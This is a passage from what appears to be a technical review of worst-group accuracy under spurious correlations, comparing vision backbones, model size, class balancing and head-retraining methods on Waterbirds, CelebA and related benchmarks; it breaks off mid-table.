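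At test time, they then prevented patches from attending to others beyond a certain distance. WGA fell steadily as they tightened the limit, and at the tightest setting the network misclassified every test image in the smallest group. But the network had been fine-tuned without the limit, so the experiment shows that this network needs long-range attention, not that one trained with short-range attention would be less robust. Swin transformers limit attention to small windows, which shift between layers, and Swin-B still reached 87.5%.

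Another proposed explanation is that transformers learn more from the few counterexamples. Ghosal and colleagues removed growing shares of the 56 waterbirds on land from the training set. Both ViT-S/16 and BiT R50x1 got worse, but BiT fell faster and was close to chance once 90% were gone. Tu and colleagues found something similar for pretrained language models.

The advantage is smaller with another transformer, DeiT III-S. Ghosal and Li compared it with BiT R50x1 after shrinking every group of the training set by the same factor. With a quarter of the data, DeiT III-S scored 63.7% and BiT R50x1 scored 63.1%. With a tenth, which included only five images of waterbirds on land, they scored 54.9% and 49.3%.

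The lead also disappears when the backbone is frozen. With linear probes on ImageNet-21k features, ViT-B/16 and BiT R50x3 both had a WGA of 68.3%, while ViT-S/16 had 35.9% and BiT R50x1 had 62.1%. ViT-S/16 probably does worse partly because it supplies only 384 features to the head, while BiT R50x1 supplies 2,048. Even on the training images, the ViT-S/16 probe got 39.3% of the worst group right, compared with 98.0% for BiT. Fine-tuned scores are therefore a poor reason to choose a small ViT for someone who plans to train only a new head.

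### Two different CelebA tasks

Ghosal and colleagues' 94.1% for ViT-B/16 on CelebA doesn't conflict with the 51% base WGA of Izmailov and colleagues' best model, because the scores come from different tasks. Izmailov and colleagues used the standard blond-hair task, while Ghosal and colleagues used gray hair, following *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021).

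The shortcut is much weaker in the gray-hair task. One in five of the gray-haired people in its training data is a woman (802 of 4,010), whereas only about one in 17 of the blond people in the standard task is a man. The classes are probably better balanced too. Ghosal and colleagues' figures imply that about 80% of the men have gray hair and 80% of the women do not. If so, the training set has about 8,000 portraits, half of them gray-haired, whereas only 15% of the portraits in the standard task are blond.

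The task itself is the most likely cause of the difference. Architecture can't explain it, because even the lowest-scoring BiT got 87.7% on gray hair. Class balancing and model selection can have large effects on the blond-hair task. Izmailov and colleagues got a WGA of 44.0% from a ResNet-50 with ERM, 46.1% when they sampled both classes equally, and 76.8% when they also chose the stopping point by validation WGA. But Izmailov and colleagues used neither step for the 78 models, and Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned with ERM for a fixed number of steps.

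A later experiment supports this. Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025), in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, fine-tuned four networks on CelebA and measured worst-group accuracy. Among the transformers, ViT-S scored 43.0% and Swin-T 44.6%. Among the convolutional networks, ResNet-50 scored 42.7% and ConvNeXtV2-T 44.8%. The paper's appendix swaps the class and the spurious feature in its task description, but the group sizes and scores match the standard blond-hair task. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, list only 180 blond men in the test set, so a 2-point difference in accuracy on that group is about four portraits.

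### Equal size and equal tuning

On Waterbirds, Zhang and colleagues made a more closely matched comparison than the earlier studies. They took eight networks with 20 to 30 million parameters, all pretrained on ImageNet-1k, and tried the same 12 combinations of learning rate and weight penalty for each. They averaged the results over 16 runs. Each run used only half the training images, because the main experiment tested whether an attacker could tell which images a network had seen. That left 28 images of waterbirds on land, which helps explain the low scores. The last column gives Ghosal and Li's results with the full training set.

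| Network | Type | WGA, Zhang and colleagues | WGA, Ghosal and Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 34.4% | not tested |
| BiT R50x1 | Convolutional | 42.4% | 63.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 47.7% | 63.2% |
| ConvNeXtV2-T | Convolutional | 51.9% | not tested |
| Hiera-T | Transformer | 43.6% | not tested |
| ViT-S | Transformer | 43.7% | not tested |
| DeiT III-S | Transformer | 51.5% | 65.1% |
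| Swin-T | Transformer | 52.1% | 50.7% |

The best transformer and the best convolutional network are practically tied, while the convolutional networks differ from one another by more than 17 points. Comparing only ResNet-50 with Swin-T would wrongly suggest that transformers are far more robust. The pretraining recipes still differ, which matters because ViT-S and DeiT III-S have the same architecture but are 8 points apart.

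Zhang and colleagues also question the earlier evaluation, partly because their DeiT scored 4.7 points higher than the one Ghosal and colleagues tested. This criticism is weak because Zhang and colleagues used DeiT III, while Ghosal and colleagues tested the original DeiT. Ghosal and Li report a higher score for DeiT III-S than Zhang and colleagues do, though with twice as much training data.

The two studies also disagree about whether ConvNeXt-T or Swin-T is better. Ghosal and Li found ConvNeXt-T ahead by 12.5 points, while Zhang and colleagues found Swin-T ahead by 4.4. Both studies used versions pretrained on ImageNet-1k, so which network does better must depend on the amount of fine-tuning data, the fine-tuning settings or the particular pretrained weights.

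Results for a single architecture vary just as much. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a base-sized ViT on Waterbirds and got a WGA of 69.9% with ImageNet-21k pretraining and 49.4% with ImageNet-1k pretraining. The higher result is still 19 points below the score Ghosal and colleagues reported for ViT-B/16. After Ye and colleagues retrained the head with more weight on uncertain mistakes, the two versions reached 86.8% and 86.4%. Most of the 20-point gap between them therefore came from how the original heads weighted the features.

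## Do larger backbones rely less on spurious features?

Larger backbones usually rely less on spurious features if they are pretrained and the data for the new task are suitably balanced. Size alone doesn't help, because a larger network also has more capacity to memorize the few images that contradict the shortcut. Early results seemed to conflict. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that larger models did worse on the worst group, while *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) found that they did as well as smaller models or better. The two studies used different training objectives, and the larger models in the later study often had better features too.

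### How a model can fit everything and learn the wrong rule

Sagawa and colleagues minimized a reweighted loss in which each group counts equally, regardless of size. On Waterbirds, this makes each image of a waterbird on land count about 19 times as much as one of a waterbird on water. On CelebA, they trained ten-layer ResNets with widths from 1 to 96. The narrowest network had the best worst-group accuracy (WGA) on the test set, 74.4%, although it misclassified 12.4% of the worst group's training images. Networks wide enough to fit every training image had a test WGA below 40%.

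The Waterbirds models were linear classifiers trained on between 1 and 10,000 random mixtures of the features from a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18. Worst-group accuracy peaked at 73.4% with 90 mixed features, and no model large enough to fit every training image got above 57.6%. Average accuracy improved with model size on both datasets.

With ordinary training (ERM), worst-group accuracy was below 50% on CelebA and about 56% on Waterbirds for models of every size. The large reweighted models did about as badly, which suggests that the extra capacity cancelled the benefit of reweighting.

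As with Group DRO, reweighting has little effect once a model fits every training image, because almost no loss remains. Many different sets of weights fit all the images, and training tends toward the smallest. In a linear version of the problem, Sagawa and colleagues compare the squared size of the weights that each rule needs:

background rule: at most a + b · n_min

bird rule: at least c · n,

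where n_min is the number of minority examples, n is the number of all examples, and a, b and c are constants. Each rule has to memorize its own exceptions, which are the minority examples for the background rule and, if the bird features are noisy, a fixed share of the whole training set for the bird rule. When the minority is small enough, the background rule needs smaller weights, so training favors it.

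Their theorem shows that a large enough model has a worst-group error of at least 2/3, while a model with no spare features for memorizing can stay below 1/4. The proof assumes that at most one training example in 2,001 contradicts the shortcut. In Waterbirds, one in 20 does, so the theorem explains the mechanism but doesn't predict real scores.

Simulations support the explanation. The largest models did best on the worst group when noise replaced the spurious features or when all groups were the same size.

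The trend also reversed when Sagawa and colleagues discarded data to cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left only 3.4% of CelebA. Larger models then did better, and WGA reached 84.9%. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a rule based on the background misclassifies 240 Waterbirds training images and a rule based on blurred bird features misclassifies 600. A balanced subset has 224 images. The background rule misclassifies 112 of them, but the bird rule, at the same error rate as before, misclassifies only 28, so a model that uses the bird rule now has fewer images to memorize.

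### More capacity or better features?

Pham and colleagues used ERM because they were studying what to do without group labels. They varied the depth and width of several convolutional networks and of BERT, with and without pretraining, and trained each model until it fit its training data.

The worst-group accuracy of pretrained models rose steadily with size on Waterbirds and on the sentence pairs of MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, the worst-group error of a ResNet-152 was about 18% lower than that of a ResNet-18. Size made little difference on CelebA, either for predicting hair color or for predicting lipstick, where earrings are the spurious feature. It also made little difference for networks trained from scratch.

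These results are compatible with the earlier ones, since neither set showed that increasing model size was harmful under ERM. Increasing size was harmful when reweighting had already made the small models perform well.

The two groups also scaled different things. In the 2020 experiment on Waterbirds, every model received features from the same ResNet-18, so the larger models had more capacity to memorize but no new information about birds. A pretrained ResNet-152 has more capacity and probably also clearer bird features. If those features are clear enough, even a network that can fit every training image has fewer exceptions to memorize when it classifies by bird than when it classifies by background. This would explain why only pretrained networks gained from size, though Pham and colleagues did not test it directly.

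Larger backbones did not perform as well as training with group labels in these experiments. Pham and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 39.5% on Waterbirds with ERM, compared with 84.6% in earlier work for Group DRO, which uses group labels. They recommend larger pretrained models when the groups are unknown.

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) later looked for memorization inside a fine-tuned network. It measured a ResNet-50's accuracy on each Waterbirds group after ERM.

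| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Landbird on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |

Accuracy drops by more than 12 points between training and test on both minority groups, but by less than 2 on the majority groups. Switching off the one to three channels with the largest weights or gradients, out of the thousands in the network, changed training accuracy by up to 12 points on the minority groups and by at most about 2 on the majority groups. Test accuracy on the minority groups stayed fairly stable, as expected if these channels mainly stored particular training images.

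But memorization explains only part of this network's failure, because the network misclassified 64% of the test images and 52% of the training images of landbirds on water. It was far from fitting every training image, so its results don't show what happens in the largest models.

### Why class balancing decides the trend

In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained models and varied how they balanced the classes, which requires class labels but no knowledge of the shortcut. They used six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, from 3.4 to 88 million parameters, three Swin transformers, and five BERT models of up to 109 million parameters. They trained for a long time without early stopping to let overfitting take full effect.

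They compared three common ways to balance classes. Subsetting discards images from the larger class until both are the same size. Upsampling keeps all the images but draws from each class equally often. Upweighting gives more weight to the smaller class's loss. They also proposed a mixture, which discards some images from the larger class, for example until it is twice the size of the smaller one, and then upsamples.

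With a suitable class-balancing method, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy (WGA). The gains reached 12 points among models that fit every training example and 40 points among models that did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, WGA stayed flat or fell as models grew. The worst declines were on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments in which the toxic ones more often mention a group such as Muslims or women, so a model can use these mentions as a shortcut for detecting toxicity. Average accuracy rose with size regardless of how the researchers balanced the classes, so it did not reflect these declines.

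The best method depends on which class contains the small groups. In CelebA, the rare group is blond men, who belong to the smaller class. Upsampling draws each blond portrait, including the 1,387 of men, about 3.4 times per pass through the data, or 67 times in 20 passes. With both upsampling and upweighting, WGA on CelebA and CivilComments rose early in training and then collapsed. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the models overfit to the repeated minority examples. Subsetting avoids this repetition and discards only portraits of people who are not blond, a class with plenty of both men and women.

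In Waterbirds, landbirds on water are one of the rare groups, but they belong to the larger class. Subsetting cuts that class from 3,682 images to 1,113 and leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water, which lowered worst-group accuracy.

The table shows the method that did best for the largest ConvNeXt-V2 or BERT model.

| Dataset | Larger class : smaller class | Best method | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
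| Waterbirds | 3.3 : 1 | Mixture, 2 : 1 | 81.1% |
| CelebA | 5.7 : 1 | Subsetting | 74.1% |
| CivilComments | 7.9 : 1 | Mixture, 3 : 1 | 77.6% |

Choosing the method by validation accuracy on the worse class, which needs no group labels, led to the same choice on all three datasets.

Size probably interacts with balancing because a larger network can memorize repeated examples more easily. If the balancing method repeats examples, some of the extra capacity goes into memorizing them, whereas changing which images the network trains on gives better features more chance to help. Memorization can't be the whole explanation, though. On Waterbirds and CelebA, WGA kept rising well past the size at which models fit every training image, while on CivilComments it fell slightly, and LaBonte and colleagues could not explain the difference.

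They also repeated the ResNet experiments of Pham and colleagues with balanced classes. On Waterbirds, WGA rose much more clearly with size, both for linear probes and for fine-tuned networks. On CelebA, balancing raised WGA at every size, but the trend across sizes stayed flat, although ConvNeXt-V2 had improved with size on the same task. Scaling may therefore help one model family but not another. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* reports that in zero-shot use, where there is no new training to balance, larger models scored on average 4.2 points lower in WGA on UrbanCars than smaller models that were otherwise matched.

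### Larger transformers put less attention on the object

Better features could come from a network that concentrates more on the object, but Rammohan and colleagues found the opposite in self-supervised vision transformers. These networks have a summary token, an extra list of numbers that collects information from the patches and usually serves as the image's features. In the last layer, the summary token draws on patch j with attention weight aⱼ, averaged over the several attention calculations that the layer runs in parallel. The measure is

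attention mass = (sum of aⱼ over patches inside the object's box) / (sum of aⱼ over all patches),

where the box is a rectangle that people drew around the object. The table gives attention mass on Waterbirds.

| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 21 million to 86 million | 68.9% | 64.9% |
| DINOv2 | 21 million to 1.1 billion | 82.0% | 60.8% |
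| DINOv3 | 21 million to 6.7 billion | 76.7% | 57.7% |
| iBOT | 21 million to 307 million | 69.6% | 55.7% |
| MAE | 86 million to 632 million | 47.4% | 37.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 86 million to 1 billion | 48.0% | 52.2% |

In each of the first five families, all self-supervised, the largest model puts less attention on the bird than the smallest does. The drop is smaller and less regular on ImageNet, where DINOv3's attention mass rises from 72.3% to 74.0% at 86 million parameters, then falls to 64.9% in the largest model.

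OpenCLIP doesn't follow the trend. Its smallest model has the lowest attention mass of the four sizes tested, and its 304-million-parameter model has the highest, at 56.1%. Other small models can also have a low attention mass. A small supervised transformer had 39.4%, compared with 68.9% for a DINO model with the same architecture and pretraining images. The training objective made a bigger difference in this comparison than size did within any family.

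Part of the decline comes from the last layers of large models. The DINOv2 models have registers, which are extra tokens that belong to no part of the image and that the network can use for storage. In the largest model, attention mass on the bird peaks in the 32nd of 40 layers and then falls by 13 points, while the registers' share of the summary token's attention grows from 41% to 55%. The two smaller models show no such shift. Registers are not the root cause, however, because the gap between the smallest and largest models is wider without them (37 points instead of 21).

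### Why attention is not reliance

Attention mass measures where the summary token gets its information in one layer, but not what that information is or whether a classifier uses it. By the last layer, the patches have exchanged information many times, so a patch of sky may carry information about the bird. The summary token also keeps information it collected in earlier layers. Even if the token contains information about the background, the classifier's head can give that information no weight.

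Linear probes on the same DINOv2 models show how far the two can diverge. Rammohan and colleagues trained them on full images with ERM.

| DINOv2 model | Attention mass, Waterbirds | WGA, Waterbirds | WGA, MetaShift cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 million parameters | 82.0% | 72.7% | 56.0% |
| 86 million | 76.4% | 84.0% | 68.2% |
| 300 million | 65.0% | 89.3% | 79.2% |
| 1.1 billion | 60.8% | 92.8% | 76.8% |

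On Waterbirds, WGA rises by 20 points while attention mass falls by 21. On cats and dogs, WGA also rises by about 20 points overall, but it peaks at the second-largest model. The largest model scores 2.4 points lower, a drop too small to show that scaling has begun to hurt. On a harder MetaShift task with eight kinds of animal, the two largest models tie at 75.9% on the worst class.

An invented example shows how features can improve while attention gets worse. Suppose the bird signal in the summary token is the attention on the bird times the clarity of the bird's patches, with noise of standard deviation 0.6. In the small model, attention is 0.82 and clarity is 1, so the signal is 0.82, and a rule based on it misclassifies about 9% of birds. In the large model, attention drops to 0.61 but clarity is 2, so the signal rises to 1.22 and the error rate falls to about 2%. The background doesn't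 match the bird in 5% of Waterbirds training images, so ERM would favor the background with the small model and the bird with the large one.

This reasoning can't explain the result on cats and dogs. In this version of the task, every cat in the training set is indoors and every dog outdoors, and the test set reverses this. The setting predicts the label perfectly in training, so the head has no exceptions to learn from and tends to rely on whichever signal is stronger in the features. A WGA of almost 80% suggests that the larger models represent the animal more strongly relative to its setting, even if their last layer gives the animal less attention.

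### Attention from a small model, features from a large one

Rammohan and colleagues separated the two effects by using one model to position a crop and another to supply the features. The first model's attention map determined the position of a square crop, 64 pixels wide, in a 224-by-224 image. They enlarged the crop, passed it through the second model and trained a linear classifier on the resulting features, without group labels. The table gives WGA on Waterbirds for every pairing of DINOv2 models, by number of parameters.

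| Model that chooses the crop | Features: 21 million | Features: 86 million | Features: 300 million | Features: 1.1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 million | 80.4% | 90.5% | 93.1% | 94.4% |
| 86 million | 77.9% | 88.6% | 91.0% | 93.5% |
| 300 million | 67.9% | 75.5% | 85.2% | 86.0% |
| 1.1 billion | 71.7% | 81.6% | 86.4% | 89.9% |
| No crop | 72.7% | 84.0% | 89.3% | 92.8% |

The smallest model produces the best crops regardless of which model supplies the features, and the largest model produces the best features regardless of which model supplies the crops. With crops from the smallest model, switching from the smallest to the largest feature model adds 14 points. With features from the largest model, switching from the largest to the smallest crop model adds 4.5 points. Increasing model size therefore helps the features more than it harms the attention. Crops from the smallest model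 even did slightly better than crops centered on human-drawn boxes, which gave 93.8%.

Using a small model for cropping and the largest model for features beat using the largest model for both on all five datasets tested. The benefit is less consistent over the largest model on the full image, which is the fairer comparison for someone choosing a backbone. In the main version of the method, which adds a second, smaller crop, WGA rose from 92.8% to 95.3% on Waterbirds and from 52.4% to 64.6% on the many-to-many version of Spawrious. It hardly changed on cats and dogs (76.8% to 76.6%), and accuracy on the worst of the eight animals fell from 75.9% to 70.8%. Cropping can remove useful parts of the animal along with the background.

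Cropping also enlarges the object, which could help on its own. Fatima and colleagues found that most of the ImageNet models they tested rely heavily on the background when the object is small and far from the center. When Rammohan and colleagues enlarged the full Waterbirds images to 518 pixels, the smallest DINOv2 model's WGA rose from 72.7% to 81.6%, slightly more than it gained from cropping. On cats and dogs, WGA was 60.9% with enlarging and 68.3% with cropping, so removing the background probably mattered more there.

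Large differences in attention can have modest effects on accuracy. When DINOv3 models chose the crops and the largest DINOv2 model supplied the features, accuracy on the worst group or class averaged 76.2% across the five datasets with the smallest crop model and 73.4% with the largest. The gap is 2.8 points, although the two crop models' attention mass on Waterbirds differs by 19 points.

Choosing a different layer also removes much of the large models' disadvantage. Rammohan and colleagues used ImageNet to find the layer whose attention best matched the objects' bounding boxes, then used that layer to crop images in the other datasets. The largest DINOv2 model's own crops then gave a WGA of 95.0% on Waterbirds, almost the same as the 95.3% from the smallest model's crops. But across five model families and five datasets, the smallest model's last layer was still the better choice in 16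 of 25 cases.

Locating the object doesn't help when the spurious feature is part of it. In CelebA, the class depends on the hair, but the last-layer attention of the smallest DINOv2 model goes mainly to the face or lower body. Cropping by attention lowered worst-group accuracy (WGA) from 31.1% to 23.3%. Training an add-on network of about 3,000 parameters to redirect the attention to the hair raised WGA to 66.1%.

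## Does the backbone matter more than the mitigation method?

Whether the backbone matters more than the mitigation method depends on the dataset. On Waterbirds, a strong backbone with an ordinary head does about as well as a weaker one with a good mitigation method. On CelebA, the method matters much more. When every training image follows the shortcut, a better backbone helps, but methods that rebalance the groups don't.

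### The case for the backbone alone

Mehta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) make the strongest claim for the backbone in *You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations*, where "embeddings" are the features the backbone produces. They trained an ordinary linear head on a frozen backbone and reached 90.1% worst-group accuracy (WGA) on Waterbirds. The best published figure they cite is 89.2%, from Group DRO, which fine-tunes the whole network and needs a group label for every training image.

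The experiments covered ResNets, RegNetYs and vision transformers of several sizes. Some were pretrained on ImageNet, some on SWAG, a much larger set of images labelled with their hashtags, and some on SWAG and then ImageNet. For each backbone, the head was trained with ERM for 20 epochs using nine combinations of learning rate and weight penalty, and the combination with the best WGA was kept. Each score is an average of three runs.

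| Backbone | ImageNet only | SWAG | SWAG, then ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegNetY-16GF | 64.6% | 80.8% | 83.1% |
| RegNetY-32GF | 67.2% | 83.0% | 85.7% |
| RegNetY-128GF | not tested | 84.4% | 87.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 65.3% | 74.9% | 77.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | 66.7% | 78.9% | 87.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | not tested | 82.1% | 90.1% |

The 16 backbones pretrained only on ImageNet scored between 57.8% and 69.7%. A ResNet-50 scored highest, ahead of the much deeper ResNet-152 (67.1%), so size hardly helped without more data. ViT-L/16 gained 12 points from SWAG and another 8 from further training on ImageNet, whose labels include many kinds of birds.

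These results don't show that the backbone matters more than the method, because Group DRO reached 89.2% with an ImageNet ResNet-50. With the same backbone, ERM reached 69.7% when it trained only the head and 72.6% when it fine-tuned the whole network. Group DRO therefore improved on fine-tuned ERM by about 17 points, while replacing the frozen ResNet-50 with ViT-H/14 added 20. One could equally conclude that a good method makes up for a weak backbone. ViT-H/14's lead of 0.9 points over Group DRO is also no larger than the standard deviation between runs.

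Mehta and colleagues did not combine ViT-H/14 with a mitigation method. Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned a ConvNeXt Large that reached a similar score, 88.9%, without DFR and 97.2% with it. Even on Waterbirds, a good backbone is probably not enough without a mitigation method.

### Fifty times the size, or DFR

Rammohan and colleagues fitted an ordinary linear probe and a DFR head to the smallest DINOv2 model (21 million parameters) and the largest (1.1 billion). The table gives WGA, except in the row for eight animals, which gives worst-class accuracy.

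| Dataset | Small, probe | Large, probe | Small, DFR | Large, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.7% | 92.8% | 90.4% | 96.4% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 25.0% | 52.4% | 49.9% | 73.9% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 71.7% | 77.7% | 74.9% | 89.9% |
| MetaShift, cats and dogs | 56.0% | 76.8% | 54.5% | 74.2% |
| MetaShift, eight animals | 63.2% | 75.9% | 72.0% | 76.6% |

Subtracting gives the number of points that each change adds:

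| Dataset | Size, with probe | Size, with DFR | DFR, small model | DFR, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 20.1 | 6.0 | 17.7 | 3.6 |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 27.4 | 24.0 | 24.9 | 21.5 |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 6.0 | 15.0 | 3.2 | 12.2 |
| MetaShift, cats and dogs | 20.8 | 19.7 | −1.5 | −2.6 |
| MetaShift, eight animals | 12.7 | 4.6 | 8.8 | 0.7 |

Using a larger model helps more than replacing a probe with DFR on all five datasets, but usually not by much. The large model with a probe beats the small model with DFR by 22 points on cats and dogs and by 2 to 4 points on the other four.

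The result also depends on the starting model. The 86-million-parameter model with DFR scores higher than the largest model with a probe on three of the five datasets, with 94.0% on Waterbirds, 69.7% on Spawrious many-to-many, and 84.5% on Spawrious one-to-one. On those datasets, someone who already has the medium-sized model would gain more from adding DFR than from switching to the largest model with a probe.

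On Waterbirds, the gains from a larger backbone and from DFR overlap a great deal, so no single number for the effect of the backbone is correct. Going from the small model with a probe to the large one with DFR adds 23.7 points. If we change the size first, size accounts for 20.1 of those points and DFR for 3.6. If we apply DFR first, DFR accounts for 17.7 and size for 6.0.

Part of this overlap arises because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The large model cuts the probe's worst-group error from 27.3% to 7.2%, about a quarter of its original value. With DFR, it cuts the error from 9.6% to 3.6%, a bit more than a third of its original value. In relative terms, size helps almost as much after DFR as before.

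### Why a better backbone leaves less to correct

A simplified calculation shows where the rest of the overlap could come from. The Waterbirds training set has 3,498 images of landbirds on land backgrounds and 56 of waterbirds on land backgrounds. To maximize training accuracy, a classifier should call a bird on land a waterbird only if its appearance is more than 3,498/56 = 62 times as likely for a waterbird as for a landbird. On balanced data, this threshold drops to 1, so DFR changes the answer only for birds whose appearance favors "waterbird" by less than 62 to 1. A good backbone leaves few waterbirds in that range.

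Suppose the evidence from the bird follows a bell curve for each class, and the two curves have the same width and lie d standard deviations apart. Accuracy on waterbirds on land is then

balanced head: Φ(d/2)

ordinary head: Φ(d/2 − ln(62)/d),

where Φ is the bell-curve function used for effective robustness. A better backbone has a larger d, which raises the first term and shrinks the penalty ln(62)/d.

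The small and large DINOv2 models have DFR scores of 90.4% and 96.4%, which correspond to d = 2.6 and d = 3.6. The formula predicts 39% and 74% for an ordinary head at these values, so DFR's gain should fall from 51 points to 22. The measured gain also falls, from 17.7 points to 3.6, but the ordinary heads did far better than predicted. They evidently rely on the background less than this ideal classifier would, perhaps because they have hundreds of features and few training images.

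A larger backbone and a mitigation method can improve results more together than the sum of their separate gains. On one-to-one Spawrious, increasing model size alone adds 6.0 points and DFR alone adds 3.2, but combining them adds 18.2. The large model seems to have had better features that its ordinary head wasn't using.

### When there is nothing to balance

DFR slightly lowered WGA on cats and dogs, where every training cat is indoors and every training dog outdoors. The loss on group-balanced data is

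½ (L_indoor cats + L_outdoor dogs),

and a head that uses only the setting can make this as small as one that uses only the animal. Giving more weight to indoor dogs changes nothing if there aren't any. Group DRO has the same problem, since it can't minimize the loss of a group with no images. A larger backbone still adds about 20 points, with or without DFR.

On the eight animals, no class appears in the same context in training and testing, yet DFR improved the small model by 8.8 points. This may be because balancing the groups also reduces class imbalance. The training set has 1,188 pictures of horses and only 57 of zebras, while the test set has 2,230 of zebras.

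Some mitigation methods don't need counterexamples because they remove the background from the image. Rammohan and colleagues tested attention-guided crops, using the smallest model for both the crops and the features. Combined with DFR, the crops raised WGA on cats and dogs from 54.5% to 67.7%. On many-to-many Spawrious, crops with an ordinary probe raised the smallest model from 25.0% to 58.1%, above the largest model's 52.4% on full images. A method that takes little compute can therefore help more than a fiftyfold increase in model size if it suits the shortcut.

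Changing the type of backbone can matter even more. In zero-shot use, with no mitigation, OpenCLIP scored 88.8% on cats and dogs and 82.1% on many-to-many Spawrious, higher than any of the DINOv2 models with DFR. But it scored only 46.9% on Waterbirds. TTR, a method that tries to isolate the main object in each image before classification, raised this to 76.9% but lowered the scores on the other datasets except many-to-many Spawrious, which improved slightly.

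### Four backbones and five ways to train a head

DINOv2's sizes are a narrow choice of backbones, and DFR is only one method. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (November 2026) crosses four backbones with five ways to train the head:

- ERM.
- Balanced subsampling, which fits the head once to training images with equally many from each group.
- Group DRO applied only to the head.
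- AFR, which gives more weight to images that a first head gets wrong.
- DFR.

The paper is mainly about attaching reliable sets of possible labels to each prediction, but it also reports worst-group accuracy (WGA). The first table gives results for all five methods on the ResNet-50.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.0% | 41.6% |
| Balanced subsampling | 63.2% | 75.3% |
| Group DRO, head only | 65.4% | 75.7% |
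| AFR | 68.6% | 43.4% |
| DFR | 81.2% | 85.1% |

The second compares ERM with the best method for each backbone. On Waterbirds, DFR was best for every backbone. On CelebA, it was best for the ResNet-50, and Group DRO was best for the other three. Some ERM entries are ranges, inferred from the 30% minimum that these runs passed and the fact that ERM reached 63% only with DINOv2 on Waterbirds.

| Backbone | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, best | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, best |
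|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 51.0% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 85.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30–63% | 83.8% | 30–63% | 90.5% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 84% | 94.9% | 20.3% | 84.6% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet labels | 30–63% | 87.7% | 26.3% | 87.4% |

Backbone and method matter about equally on Waterbirds if the head is ordinary, but the method clearly matters more on CelebA. On Waterbirds, WGA varies by 30 points across methods on the ResNet-50. Across backbones, it varies by at least 33 points with ERM but only 14 with DFR. On CelebA, WGA varies by 44 points across methods on the ResNet-50. Across backbones, it varies by at least 21 points with ERM and by 6 when each backbone uses its best method.

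These ranges include runs that the paper leaves out of its main analysis. It excludes 33 of 200 runs because their WGA falls below a minimum that differs by method. The excluded runs are all 20 AFR runs on CelebA, the ten ERM runs on CelebA with DINOv2 and ViT-B/16, and three single runs of other methods. Excluding low scores makes sense for the paper's main question, but here it would hide some of the largest differences between methods.

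With the three transformers, AFR's WGA on CelebA was between 1.3% and 2.9%, because the head classified about 86% of the people as blond when only about 15% were. Including these runs would widen the range across methods to more than 80 points, but that range would reflect a bad default setting more than the effect of mitigation in general. Even when AFR's setting was chosen on the evaluation images themselves, its WGA stayed below 48% with every backbone.

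The ResNet-50 isn't quite comparable with the other backbones either. The researchers trained it on each task before freezing it, using a deliberately simple recipe, but they didn't train the other three backbones on the tasks. The ResNet-50's DFR score on Waterbirds is about 12 points below the one Kirichenko and colleagues got. Without the ResNet-50, the gap between backbones on Waterbirds with DFR falls from 14 points to 11.

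The same researchers also fine-tuned the whole ResNet-50 with Group DRO and then fitted an ordinary ERM head to the result. WGA on Waterbirds was 73.8%, compared with 51.6% after fine-tuning with ERM. This gain could be compatible with the finding that Group DRO mostly changes the head. Izmailov and colleagues based that finding on how well a balanced head can predict the bird class from the features, and a method could leave that unchanged while weakening the background information enough for an ordinary head to do better. The two versions also used different optimizers, weight penalties and numbers of passes over the data, so Group DRO may not account for the whole gain. On CelebA, the gain was only 7 points.

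The two ViTs that Ye and colleagues fine-tuned on Waterbirds can be compared with a ResNet-50, before and after their head-retraining method, Evidential Alignment.

| Backbone | ERM | Evidential Alignment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k | 72.6% | 92.2% | 19.6 |
| ViT-Base, ImageNet-1k | 49.4% | 86.4% | 37.0 |
| ViT-Base, ImageNet-21k | 69.9% | 86.8% | 16.9 |

The backbones differ by 23 points with ERM but by only 6 after the method, which adds at least 17 points to each. The method matters more here, but none of these backbones is very strong by current standards. The largest DINOv2 model starts at 92.8%, so any method could add at most 7.2 points.

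### Why strong backbones still fail on CelebA

The answer can change a lot with the dataset. With an ordinary head, DINOv2 had the best WGA of the four backbones on Waterbirds (84%) but the lowest known WGA on CelebA (20.3%). Fine-tuning doesn't solve the problem, since none of the 78 models of Izmailov and colleagues got above 51% on CelebA without DFR.

The threshold calculation helps explain this. The CelebA training set has 66,874 men who are not blond and 1,387 who are, so the evidence from a man's hair has to favor "blond" by more than 48 to 1 before an ordinary classifier should label him blond. For a woman, about 3 to 1 is enough. If the evidence favors "blond" by 20 to 1, the classifier with the highest training accuracy will label a woman blond and a man not blond.

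Replacing 62 with 48 in the formula gives a rough estimate of an ordinary head's score on blond men, based on the score with a balanced head.

| Backbone | Best WGA with mitigation | Predicted for an ordinary head | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
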